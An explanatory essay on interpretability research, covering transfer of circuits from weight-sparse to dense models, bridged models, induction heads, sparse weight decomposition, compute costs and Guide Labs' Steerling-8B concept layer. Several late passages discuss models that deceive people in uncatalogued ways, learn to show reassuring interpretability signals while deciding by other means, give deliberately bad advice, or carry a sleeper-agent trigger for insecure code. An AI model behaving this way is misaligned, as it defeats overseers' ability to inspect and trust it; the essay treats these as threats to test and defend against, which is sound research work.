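How performance declines as the text gets longer could help distinguish these explanations. An averaging head loses half its signal each time the text doubles in length, starting with the shortest lists. A head with a gap of 8 would still give its favoured token about 92 percent of the attention at 256 tokens, the longest text most of these models can process. Comments containing complete pairs of brackets would also be a useful test. They should raise the average in the sparse circuit, which detects only opening brackets, but should not cause errors in a model that matches each opening bracket with its partner.

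Research suggests that dense models share part of the sparse model's mechanism for handling brackets. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small dense transformers on an artificial language with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The first attention layer attended broadly to work out the depth at each position, much as the sparse model does. The second layer then used the depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket. The sparse model has no such step, perhaps because it only has to tell flat lists from nested ones.

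Larger dense models seem to use many mechanisms at once. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters close up to four nested parentheses in Python. They scored each attention head by whether its own output favoured the right number of parentheses. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 of the 1,024 heads were at least 70 percent accurate at exactly one of the four depths, and only one head was that accurate at all four. That head was almost always right, while the full model averaged 96 percent. When they amplified the most reliable components, some models went from 0 to around 100 percent accuracy, so those models already had sound mechanisms, but unreliable ones were overriding them.

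The most reliable heads in CodeLlama attended mainly to the first function name or to an unclosed parenthesis, which looks more like searching than averaging. But Rai and colleagues examined only components that act directly on the final prediction, so an averaging head in an earlier layer might have supplied the information those heads used.

The sparse circuit suggested an input to try, and that input made dense models fail. A safety team looking for failures could use such hints even if a different mechanism causes the failure in the dense model. The mechanism would matter to someone trying to repair the fault, because adjusting an averaging head is useless in a model that has none. It would also matter to someone arguing that a model is safe from a certain failure because it lacks the circuit that causes that failure in a sparse model.

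### How bridges connect two models

Bridges are meant to link sparse and dense models more closely than a shared mistake does. Gao and colleagues start with a trained dense model and train a new weight-sparse model alongside it, with a bridge before every attention component and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts it back. The encoder is a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the largest entries, and the decoder is a linear map. A bridge therefore has the form of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), except that its features are the sparse model's residual stream, which the sparse model must also use for its own computation.

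Training combines four goals:

1. The sparse model should predict text well, as in ordinary training.
2. When both models process the same text, the encoder should predict the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and the decoder should do the reverse.
3. If the dense model processes the text up to some point, an encoder translates the result and the sparse model finishes the job, the final predictions should match those of the dense model alone.
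4. The same should hold if the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

The last two goals involve hybrid forward passes, which start in one model and end in the other. Gao and colleagues measure the mismatch in predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. The hybrids matter because a translation can be numerically close and still lose a small signal that later layers depend on.

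Ideally, the two models would be interchangeable at every step. A four-layer model has four attention components and four MLPs, so there are 2^8 = 256 ways to choose which model performs each of the eight steps. Training covers only the few combinations that switch models once. Gao and colleagues describe this as a first-order approximation to the full set.

### The steering experiments

Gao and colleagues tested their bridges by changing one channel in a sparse model and carrying the change across to the dense model. They chose the channel by hand from a pruned circuit and measured the difference in its activation between two versions of a prompt. They then multiplied this difference by the direction the bridge assigns to that channel and added the result to the dense model's activations.

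Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the channel's value is +2 inside a double-quoted string and −2 inside a single-quoted one. Changing "double" to "single" then means changing the channel by −4. If the bridge maps the channel to the direction (0.5, 0, −0.25) in the dense model, the researchers add −4 times that direction, or (−2, 0, 1). At half strength, they add (−1, 0, 0.5).

They ran two such experiments on the same four-layer dense model, each with its own bridged sparse model. In the first, the sparse model closed strings with a circuit much like the one described earlier. When the researchers gave the dense model a double-quoted string and pushed the "quote type" channel towards its value for single quotes, the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.

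The second experiment was less successful. Python needs a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True". One channel in the second sparse model was strongly negative throughout lines that began with "if", "while" or "except", which should all end in a colon. When the researchers pushed this channel towards its "while" value on a prompt that ended in "return True", the dense model became more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was weaker. Gao and colleagues say this is consistent with partly editing the dense model's representation of the line.

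Steering of this kind shows that the dense model uses a piece of information, but not how the model computes it. For example, one program might look back for the opening quotation mark when it needs to close a string, while another sets a flag at the opening mark and carries it forward. Overwriting the quote type just before the final step would make both programs produce the wrong mark. A researcher could also find a direction for quote type without a sparse model, by averaging the dense model's activations on each kind of string and subtracting one average from the other. The bridge needs to do better than this, such as by causing fewer side effects or revealing a variable nobody thought to look for.

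A trained translation can also make two models look more alike than they are. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, studied model stitching, in which a small trained layer connects the early part of one network to the late part of another. Researchers have often taken good performance after stitching as a sign that the two networks represent similar information. But Smith and colleagues successfully stitched models trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers. A trained connection apparently needs only to tell the relevant cases apart, whatever information it uses. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* argues that the standard test fails to account for which input changes don't affect each model, and proposes a stricter test.

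Bridges are harder to satisfy than ordinary stitches because they have to work in both directions and at every layer. However, training also pushes the sparse model to imitate the dense one. If the two end up with similar circuits, that supports using the sparse model to explain that particular dense model. It is only weak evidence that sparse and dense models find the same circuits when researchers train them separately, which a general catalogue of motifs requires.

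Matching the whole computation would take much more than changing one channel. Researchers would have to intervene on each step of the sparse circuit and check that the dense model responds as predicted, including when the predicted response is no change. They would also have to do this on text unlike the bridge's training data.

### Whether sparse and dense models find the same tokens hard

Gao and colleagues give another reason to expect shared mechanisms. They found that the losses of a sparse and a dense model on individual tokens were strongly correlated, about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starting points. They call this preliminary evidence that sparse and dense models behave somewhat similarly.

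Very different mechanisms can easily produce similar behaviour of this kind. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained transformers and two kinds of recurrent network, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text. Mamba and RWKV do not use standard attention, so they cannot contain the attention circuits described here. Even so, the word probabilities from any two of these models had a correlation of at least 0.93.

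The correlation was already this high at step 80 of 4,000, when the models had learned very little. Three simple statistics explained up to 98 percent of the variation in word probabilities: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. Sparse and dense models probably agree on which tokens are hard to predict largely because some tokens are hard for any model. The high correlation is weak evidence that findings transfer, although a low one would have been a bad sign. A better test would remove the variation these statistics explain and check whether sparse and dense models still agree on the rest.

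### Induction heads as a precedent

Researchers have previously applied a finding about a circuit in a tiny model to large ones. Anthropic researchers first found induction heads in transformers with two layers and no MLPs. The circuit uses two heads. Suppose "Ms Okafor" appears in a text and "Ms" appears again later. At "Okafor", an early head records that the previous token was "Ms". At the second "Ms", a later head uses that record to find "Okafor" and copies it as the prediction.

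Working out the circuit from the weights was too hard in larger models, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, searched for its behaviour instead. They gave models a random sequence of tokens twice and looked for attention heads that, during the repeat, attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. They found such heads in models of every size they studied, except those with only one layer. The heads formed early in training, at the same time as the models suddenly got better at in-context learning (using earlier text to predict later text).

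Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models, but their evidence was weaker for larger models. They rated the evidence strong and causal for small models without MLPs, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational for large models.

Later work found that induction heads matter less in larger models, at least for learning from examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples illustrate, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model received ten worked examples of a task followed by a new case. In models with over a billion parameters, ablating induction heads did about as little damage as ablating random heads, as long as the researchers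 left the main function-vector heads intact. Ablating function-vector heads did much more damage, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, ablating either kind of head had similar effects.

Part of the disagreement is about how to define in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured how much easier it is to predict the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though that advantage shrank in larger models too. They also found that many function-vector heads start as induction heads early in training and change later.

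The history of induction heads gives reason to expect that a motif found in small models will recur in large ones, but less reason to expect that it will do the same job. Induction heads seemed to drive few-shot learning in small models, but anyone who assumed the same of a large model would have ablated the wrong heads. The small models were also dense, so the precedent shows that a circuit can carry over from small models to large ones, but not whether one can carry over from sparse models to dense ones.

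### Recurrence across sizes and architectures

Several studies from 2026 tested more widely whether circuits recur, with mixed results. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, across the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families and found their structures 52 to 82 percent similar. The paper cautions that claims about universal motifs would need much broader evidence. Its circuits for natural-language tasks were also more spread out than those for arithmetic, which makes it seem less likely that compact motifs can be found for something like deception.

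*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) is more pessimistic. It studied three models with about a billion parameters each and found that their circuits for multi-step tasks differed between architectures. If frontier models differ as much, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not carry over to Claude or GPT-4, and researchers would have to analyse each frontier model separately. The paper suggests looking for regularities within a class of models instead. For example, mixture-of-experts models might all build such circuits on heads that attend to the previous token. This hypothesis is so far based on one such model, OLMoE.

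Whether a finding carries over may depend on whether it concerns which concepts have their own circuitry or where and how a model processes them. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two code models on two languages. The same concepts had their own circuitry in both models, but the models processed those concepts at different depths and built up their circuits differently from layer to layer. Two models were too few to establish whether architecture, training data or something else caused the differences. If the pattern is general, investigators could use a catalogue of findings from sparse models as a reason to look for a signal that measures nesting depth, but they could not assume it would be in an averaging head near the start of the model.

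When a circuit fails to transfer from a sparse model to a dense one, the failure can be hard to interpret, because circuits don't always transfer between variants of a task even within a single model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) made 32 variants of four tasks, including arithmetic and indirect object identification. Circuits for one variant often failed on another variant of the same task in the same model. A researcher who used slightly different prompts for the sparse and dense models might therefore attribute to sparsity a difference that the prompts caused.

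Different wiring does not always mean different computation either. The 75 token-copying circuits described earlier had different connections but worked the same way. This fits the weak version of universality that Barez and colleagues describe, in which models learn the same algorithms but may encode them differently. However, all of these studies compared dense models with each other. A direct test would train sparse and dense models separately on the same data, work out the algorithm for each task in both, and count how often the algorithms match.

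### When a simplified model stops matching

A simplified model may closely match the original only on familiar inputs. Friedman and colleagues tested this by simplifying their bracket models after training and comparing each simplified version with the original. One simplification reduced the number of dimensions in the queries and keys of the second attention layer. With as few as four, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original still got almost everything right, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's.

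Another simplification made the second layer attend only to its highest-scoring token. The simplified model matched the original on new structures but slightly outperformed it on lists nested more deeply than any in training. A researcher relying on the simplified model would therefore have overestimated the original's reliability. Simplification can make a model look either more or less reliable than it is, and a simplified model that matches the original on one kind of unfamiliar input may not match it on another.

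The problem also appeared in models trained to predict Java code. Simplifying a single attention head, which seemed to be an induction head, reduced agreement with the original model on repeated words to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in programming languages absent from training. The simplified version made the copying mechanism look less general than it was.

These results do not apply directly to weight-sparse models, because Friedman and colleagues compressed parts of a finished model, whereas a separately trained sparse model is a different network with its own behaviour on new inputs. The results are more relevant to bridged models, which are meant to stand in for a dense model and are trained to do so on a limited set of texts. Agreement on those texts does not show that the two models will agree in situations that neither training nor testing covered, which is where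 safety researchers would most want to rely on the sparse model.

### The two proposals for frontier models

Gao and colleagues propose two ways to use their method on frontier models. One is to catalogue motifs from readable models up to the level of GPT-3, and the other is to train bridged models on narrow kinds of input. They add that bridges could also link the readable models to dense ones, so that researchers could compare the two to study superposition and interference weights, which are connections that a dense model has only because its features overlap.

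The catalogue is the less demanding proposal, because a wrong entry wastes only the time spent testing it. The bracket circuit shows how an entry could help. Its mechanism implied a failure that researchers could check for without examining the dense model's internals. But it is one example from models that complete short pieces of code, and the induction-head studies suggest that a motif's importance can change with scale. Building the catalogue would also take a lot of compute, because sparse models need much more of it than dense ones, and the method has so far produced readable models only well below the level of GPT-3.

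The other proposal is a bridged sparse model trained only on inputs that matter for safety, such as those involving deception. It would not have to reproduce all of the frontier model's knowledge, so it could be much smaller.

Deception may not be narrow in the required sense. Misleading a programmer about a bug requires an understanding of the code, the bug and what the programmer is likely to notice. A sparse model that reproduced this behaviour might need much of the same knowledge. Researchers would also have to choose the training examples, which could cover only the kinds of deception they already recognise. If the dense model deceived people in some other way, the sparse model might have no matching circuit, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the dense model was not deceptive.

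Researchers could measure this risk by leaving one known kind of deception out of the bridge's training data. If the sparse model could still predict when the dense model would deceive in that way, that would be some reason to trust it on kinds nobody has catalogued. In a fair version of the experiment, one team would plant a deceptive habit in the dense model and another team would have to find it.

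### Making the dense model's own weights sparse

A newer method borrows the idea of sparse connections but needs no second model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, published in August 2026, replace each dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ A × B

A row of new units sits between A and B. Each unit takes input from a few input entries, set by a column of A, and adds to a few output entries, set by a row of B. For example, a unit might compute z = 0.5 × (input 1) − (input 3) and add 2z to output 2. If input 1 is 4 and input 3 is 1, then z is 1 and the unit adds 2. Ablating the unit changes only its own contribution to the matrix's output, and only three connections need explaining.

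The method chooses matrices A and B to reproduce the original matrix's outputs on a small sample of real activations, while limiting the total number of nonzero entries. At a sparsity of 0.5, it replaces a matrix of a million weights with two matrices that have 500,000 nonzero entries in total. The researchers then rank the new units by their estimated effect on a task and test the highest-ranked ones by either keeping only those units or ablating them.

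Yan and colleagues used Sparse Weight Decomposition to replace one MLP matrix at a time in GPT-2 Small and in Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 27 billion parameters. They compared it with transcoders and with a variant of the weight-splitting method from Bushnaq and colleagues, using replacements that preserved the model's loss about equally well. Sparse Weight Decomposition generally needed fewer connections to reproduce or disrupt a task, and less than 1 percent as much data to fit. To check that sparsity was responsible, they also tried two exact factorisations of the same matrix with dense connections. Those needed more connections, so splitting the matrix into units was not enough on its own to produce the reduction.

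They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small at once and compared the result with a sparse model trained from scratch. Each model had about 27 million nonzero weights. Errors accumulated across the layers, leaving the decomposed model with a loss of 3.90. Further training of the nonzero values lowered the loss to 3.44, against 3.45 for the model trained from scratch. The decomposed model used 20.6 million tokens of text in total, and the other used 2.9 billion. The two models had circuits of broadly similar size on two tasks. On two others, ablating the circuits hurt the decomposed model's performance but barely hurt, or even improved, the performance of the model trained from scratch.

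The model trained from scratch in this comparison kept about a third of its weights, so it was far less sparse than the most readable weight-sparse models. Gao and colleagues kept one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models and also limited activations. Small circuits are also not necessarily readable. Yan and colleagues labelled six units from a circuit for comparing numbers, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. This is a promising start, but it is far less complete than the account of the string-closing circuit that researchers produced in a day's work on a sparse model.

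The extra training also weakens the link between the decomposed GPT-2 and the original, because its objective was to predict text rather than to imitate the original. The two models could therefore have similar losses but perform different computations. This is less of a concern when researchers replace a single matrix, because the method fits that matrix's outputs and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

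If Sparse Weight Decomposition holds up, research on weight-sparse models will have informed the study of dense ones even if the two share few circuits. Yan and colleagues say the small circuits in weight-sparse models motivated them to put sparsity on connections. That idea can be useful in a dense model even if the model counts brackets differently from a sparse one. Applying it to a dense model also avoids the compute needed to train a sparse model from scratch.

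The decomposition is not unique, because a different sample of activations, starting point or level of sparsity can produce different units. Yan and colleagues do not treat the circuits as the model's one true mechanism, and they tested only one matrix of the 27-billion-parameter model. They also warn that matching the original model's average loss does not guarantee agreement on every input or coverage of rare cases that matter for safety. They advise using the method alongside behavioural tests, not as a certificate that a model is safe.

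## What large training runs show about replacing dense models

Sparse Weight Decomposition avoids training a sparse model from scratch, but anyone who wants to deploy a readable model in place of a dense one has to do that training. Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Other designs need far less compute, and the company Guide Labs has used one to train a model with eight billion parameters, but those designs make less of the model readable.

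### Why sparse weights are expensive

Developers train language models on chips designed to multiply full blocks of numbers. A chip loads a block of weights in a predictable order and applies it to many tokens at once. Suppose only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, and those weights are scattered across the matrix. If a developer leaves the zeros in place, 999 of every 1,000 multiplications are wasted on zeros. Storing only the nonzero weights and their positions avoids this waste, but the chip then has to fetch numbers from scattered places in memory and spends much of its time waiting for them.

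A weight that is zero at one point in training may need to become nonzero later, so Gao and colleagues calculate an adjustment for every weight at each step, including the zeros. Adam, the algorithm that sets the size of each adjustment, also keeps running averages for every weight. Software that skips zeros would therefore offer limited savings unless researchers could make these calculations sparse too, which is hard to do without harming training. Gao and colleagues conclude that networks with scattered zeros are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones.

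The team thinks researchers can remove some of the overhead. Its method leaves many neurons permanently inactive, and the team believes it explores possible connection patterns inefficiently. The team is also interested in mixture-of-experts models with sparse weights, in which a chip could skip whole sub-networks. These possibilities give some support to Gao's view that the gap could shrink a lot. But reducing the overhead alone would not make weight-sparse models competitive, because the team has not kept models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, thousands of times as many.

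### From a cost factor to a lag in years

A cost factor is easier to judge as a delay. Suppose the compute behind frontier models grows by a factor g each year, and a readable design needs r times as much compute as a dense one. A developer who spends today's frontier budget on the readable design gets the ability of a dense model trained with 1/r of that budget. Frontier developers had that smaller budget L years ago, where

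g^L = r, so L = ln r / ln g

If compute grows fourfold a year and r is 100, the lag is 4.61/1.39, or about 3.3 years. The table gives the lag in years for other values. The growth rates are illustrations, not estimates.

| Yearly growth in compute | r = 2 | r = 10 | r = 100 | r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.0 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 4-fold | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 8-fold | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

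With frontier training compute growing fourfold a year, a weight-sparse model trained on a frontier budget in late 2026 would match dense models from about mid-2023 if r is 100, and from about the end of 2021 if r is 1,000. Faster growth shortens the lag in years but doesn't make the weight-sparse model more competitive, since it still only matches a dense model trained with 1/r of the compute.

The formula probably underestimates how far weight-sparse models lag behind dense ones. It assumes that their developer can match the largest budgets in the industry. If those budgets grow fourfold a year, a developer with a tenth as much money would be a further 1.7 years behind. The formula also assumes that r stays the same at every scale, but Gao and colleagues estimated r from small models. Training methods also improve over time. If the improvements help sparse models as much as dense ones,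 g should include them, which shortens the lag. If they help only dense models, r increases, which lengthens it.

The compute needed to run weight-sparse models is a separate problem that waiting doesn't solve. A weight-sparse model that eventually matched a dense model from 2023 would still need at least 100 times as much compute for each answer as that dense model did.

### SoLU and the features it hid

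Anthropic tried a much cheaper constraint in 2022. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed only the function that turns a neuron's total input into its activation. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, is

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where x lists the total inputs of the neurons in a layer, and softmax converts them into positive shares that add up to 1. Each neuron's input is multiplied by its own share, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. For instance, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A signal carried by one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), survives almost intact, while a signal spread evenly over four, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This gives the model a reason to represent each feature with a single neuron.

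Switching to SoLU alone made models perform as if they were 30 to 50 percent smaller, and it hurt larger models more. Adding a layer normalisation step after the SoLU removed this penalty. In blinded tests of the resulting models, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis about what activated a neuron for 60 percent of neurons, up from 35 percent in ordinary models. The gain was smaller in the largest models. The experiment extended beyond toy models, since Anthropic's larger models were big enough that it had to split each MLP layer across several chips.

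But the extra normalisation also gave the models a way around the constraint. Normalisation scales shrunken activations back up, as it did in Drori's pruned circuits, so a feature spread over many neurons could be almost invisible in the activations that researchers read and still regain its strength before the next layer used it. Elhage and colleagues found theoretical and experimental evidence that this was happening. They still considered SoLU a net gain because it increased the share of neurons they could understand, but they warned that it might make some features harder to interpret.

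A forum post, *Interpretability isn't free*, took this result as a hint that the core of the problem can't be solved, though one activation function is not enough to establish that. The result does give developers reason to be suspicious when a constraint doesn't hurt performance. The performance penalty disappeared when the model regained a way to use features that the readable neurons did not show, so an investigator who studied only those neurons would have missed those features.

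### How Steerling-8B works

Guide Labs kept the transformer unchanged and put its constraint at the end of the model. It released the weights of Steerling-8B in February 2026 and published a technical report later that year. The company also sells the approach. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a platform built on Steerling-8B and invited potential partners to get in touch. Nearly all the evidence about the model comes from the company, which has an interest in finding that interpretability has few drawbacks, although outsiders can test the released weights.

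Software called Atlas extracted tags from millions of training documents and merged them into 33,732 concepts, such as "Investing and Capital Markets". A classifier then labelled about 11 billion short passages with the concepts they contained. Steerling-8B learned to detect these known concepts and also learned 101,196 discovered concepts that had no labels.

For each token, the transformer produces a list of numbers, h. An ordinary language model passes h straight to an output layer, which gives every possible next word a score. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

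h = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The known and discovered parts are each a sum of concept vectors, with each vector multiplied by how active its concept is. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts can be active at a time. The residual is whatever these two parts don't capture. Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, each word's score splits into the same three parts.

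In an invented example, the word "diversify" has a score of 6.0. "Investing" contributes 2.5, "risk" 1.5, the discovered concepts 1.2 and the residual 0.8. Removing the contribution of "risk" lowers the score to exactly 4.5. An SAE attached to a dense model can only approximate this calculation because it does not reconstruct the activations perfectly.

The model was trained to predict text, detect the labelled concepts, use the discovered concepts to fill in what the labelled ones miss, and keep the two kinds from carrying the same information. The researchers also randomly switched off the residual during training so that the model would rely on it less.

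Unlike most language models, Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of producing one token after another. Guide Labs chose this design partly because a model trained with masks has learned to process text with missing words, which helps researchers estimate how much each word of a prompt mattered. The concept layer also works in ordinary next-token models, but the company has tested this only in small ones.

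### Whether the cost stays constant

Guide Labs' central claim is that the concept layer imposes a small performance penalty that stays fixed as the model grows. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, called this a fixed tax, based on a log-log plot of loss against compute in which the lines for models with and without the layer were nearly parallel. In the technical report, Madsen and colleagues instead describe the penalty as a small, fixed shift in the scaling exponents, the slopes of those lines. The two descriptions have different consequences for compute.

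Suppose a dense model's loss L falls with compute C as

L = A × C^(−a)

Parallel lines mean that the readable model's loss is always higher by the same proportion p. More compute has to cancel that proportion, so the readable model needs

r = (1 + p)^(1/a)

times as much compute as the dense one, and r is the same at every scale. If the gap is instead a constant number of nats, d, the factor is

r = (1 − d/L)^(−1/a)

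which increases as L falls. With a = 0.06, the value Madsen and colleagues fitted for ordinary next-token models, a gap of 0.1 nats at a loss of 3.0 leads to the following factors:

| Dense model's loss | r if the gap stays at 3.3 percent | r if the gap stays at 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

Even the constant percentage is too optimistic if loss has a floor, which most scaling laws assume because some words are impossible to predict. Near the floor, the dense model has little avoidable error left, so a gap that doesn't shrink eventually exceeds it. After that, no amount of compute lets the readable model catch up. The factor r stays constant only if the constraint adds a fixed percentage to the part of the loss above the floor.

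In the technical report's fits, the gap between readable and dense models shrinks as compute grows, rather than staying at a constant number of nats or a constant percentage. Adding the concept layer changed the exponent from −0.060 to −0.070 in next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 in diffusion models. On these figures, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the readable model's loss relative to the dense model's by about 2 percent for next-token models and 4 percent for diffusion models. The readable models would therefore eventually overtake the dense ones, but Madsen and colleagues do not claim this. They think the readable models' slopes are too steep because the concept layer made up as much as 89 percent of the smallest readable models, which therefore did unusually badly for their size.

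The fitted floors are also suspicious. For next-token models, the floor fell from 1.86 to 1.19 nats when the researchers added the layer, even though both kinds of model trained on the same data and a constraint on the model cannot make the text more predictable.

The comparison covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues describe. The budgets they list run from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations for models without the concept layer, about a 17-fold increase, and from 10^19 to 3.1 × 10^20 for models with it, about a 31-fold increase. Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 250 times as many as the largest models with the layer in the comparison, and the company did not train an otherwise identical model without the layer.

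It did predict Steerling-8B's loss from the small readable models, forecasting 2.61 nats against an actual 2.72. That error of 0.11 nats is as large as the gap in the example above. On the slope fitted to the small diffusion models, closing a gap of that size would take about 1.8 times as much compute, and more if the curve flattens at larger scales, as it seems to. The forecast shows that loss in this kind of readable model is fairly predictable, but not how much better a dense model would have done.

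The layer's arithmetic takes little compute. Madsen and colleagues calculate that the layer, which accounts for 4 percent of the parameters in Steerling-8B, would account for less than 1 percent in a frontier model if the library of concepts stayed the same size. The company hopes to expand the library to millions of concepts, which would bring some of the overhead back.

### The benchmark comparison

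Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with other open models on seven benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows GSM8K separately because it has a large effect on the comparison.

| Model | Average of all seven | GSM8K | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
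| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek on the average across all benchmarks but falls slightly behind both when GSM8K is excluded. Its GSM8K score was only 14.0 after the main training run and rose to 44.4 after a further 150 billion tokens of training on a mixture with much more mathematics and code. Its lead over the two older models therefore comes more from the choice of data than from the architecture.

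The company's figure of "within 10 percent" compares Steerling-8B with the average of the other models. Steerling-8B scores 23 percent below the best of them, OLMo 2. The comparison shows that a model with a concept layer can be a competent small language model. But the models differ in data, compute and training method as well as readability, so the scores don't show how much the concept layer lowers performance. All the other models date from 2025 or earlier, and none was close to the frontier by late 2026.

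### What exact attribution covers

The three parts of h always add up exactly because the residual is defined as whatever is left over. They would do so even if the concept vectors were random, so the exact sum isn't evidence of how well people understand the model. That understanding depends on how much of the prediction goes through the concepts, whether their names are accurate, and how the transformer produced them.

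On average, 87.6 percent of the contributions to Steerling-8B's scores come from concepts. That figure combines known and discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much comes from the known ones alone. It also counts contributions by size, regardless of whether they raise or lower the score. Suppose the known concepts add 5, the discovered ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1. Concepts then account for 9 of the 10 units, or 90 percent, but the final score is 2, and the residual supplies half of it.

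The evidence on how much the model depends on its residual is mixed. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters and no residual, its loss was much higher. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, levelled off at around 0.31, compared with 0.36 for a model with a residual. Ismail and colleagues' 2025 design sent everything through concepts. Steerling-8B has a residual because the researchers judged that the model would lose too much ability without one.

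Similarly, SoLU models recovered performance when they regained an unreadable channel. Steerling-8B's channel is at least visible, so an investigator can measure how much passes through it. For safety, though, the average matters less than the exceptions, because a model might seldom rely on its residual to answer multiple-choice questions and still use it for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

Concept names can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The calculation would measure the concept's effect correctly, but a reader would misunderstand what caused it. In a small study, people rated Atlas's names slightly higher than human-written names, at 3.98 against 3.50 out of 5. They judged whether a name suited a list of typical words, but not whether Steerling-8B's concept responded to the right text.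 A language model also rated how well the words that a concept promotes match its name, giving an average score of 3.77 out of 5.

*Steerling-8B*, a short forum post about the release, raised a different worry, that Guide Labs might be using "the most forbidden technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to produce reassuring signals while making its decisions by other means. The linear output layer partly answers this objection, because changing a concept's contribution changes the scores. But the layers before the concept layer may already have determined what the model will write.

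Everything before that layer is an ordinary transformer with 32 layers. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The model advises against it, and the concepts that contribute most to its answer are "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Retail Speculative Trading". These describe the subject of the answer, not the reasoning behind it, so a model that gave deliberately bad financial advice could produce much the same list. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that most of the library consists of topics, and that their definition of interpretability does not include explaining every neuron or attention head.

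A steering experiment gives more direct evidence that the earlier layers do not simply compute with the named concepts. The researchers added a concept's vector to the transformer's activations and checked whether the concept layer detected it. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their vectors. Naming the concept in the prompt gave a better combination of relevance and fluency than steering did. Steering improved after the researchers trained the model specifically to respond to it, so the improvement reflects a skill learned in that training and isn't evidence that the transformer had used these vectors all along.

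Guide Labs also argues that its models become easier to understand as they grow. *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models were better at detecting the labelled concepts and at keeping known and discovered concepts separate, and that more training data brought the concept vectors closer to their names. These useful properties all concern the concept layer and don't measure how well anyone understands the transformer, which makes up a growing share of the model. The calculation that the layer would be under 1 percent of a frontier model suggests it would add little overhead, but it also means that more than 99 percent of the parameters would lie outside the part designed to be readable.

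A sleeper agent would be a good test of what the concept layer adds. Researchers could train Steerling-8B to write insecure code in response to a hidden trigger, then ask a team that knew nothing about it to discover the behaviour from the concepts. If the active concepts were "Python" and "web development" whether or not the code was safe, the attribution would be exact but would not reveal the behaviour. If an unexpected concept became active just before the vulnerability, that would be a strong argument for using such models where security matters.

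### Who might adopt readable models

Specialised users such as hospitals and banks could afford a high price per answer for important decisions. If a dense model's answer costs a tenth of a cent, an equally able weight-sparse model's might cost between ten cents and a dollar. But these users would first need a weight-sparse model that could do the job, and current ones only complete short pieces of code.

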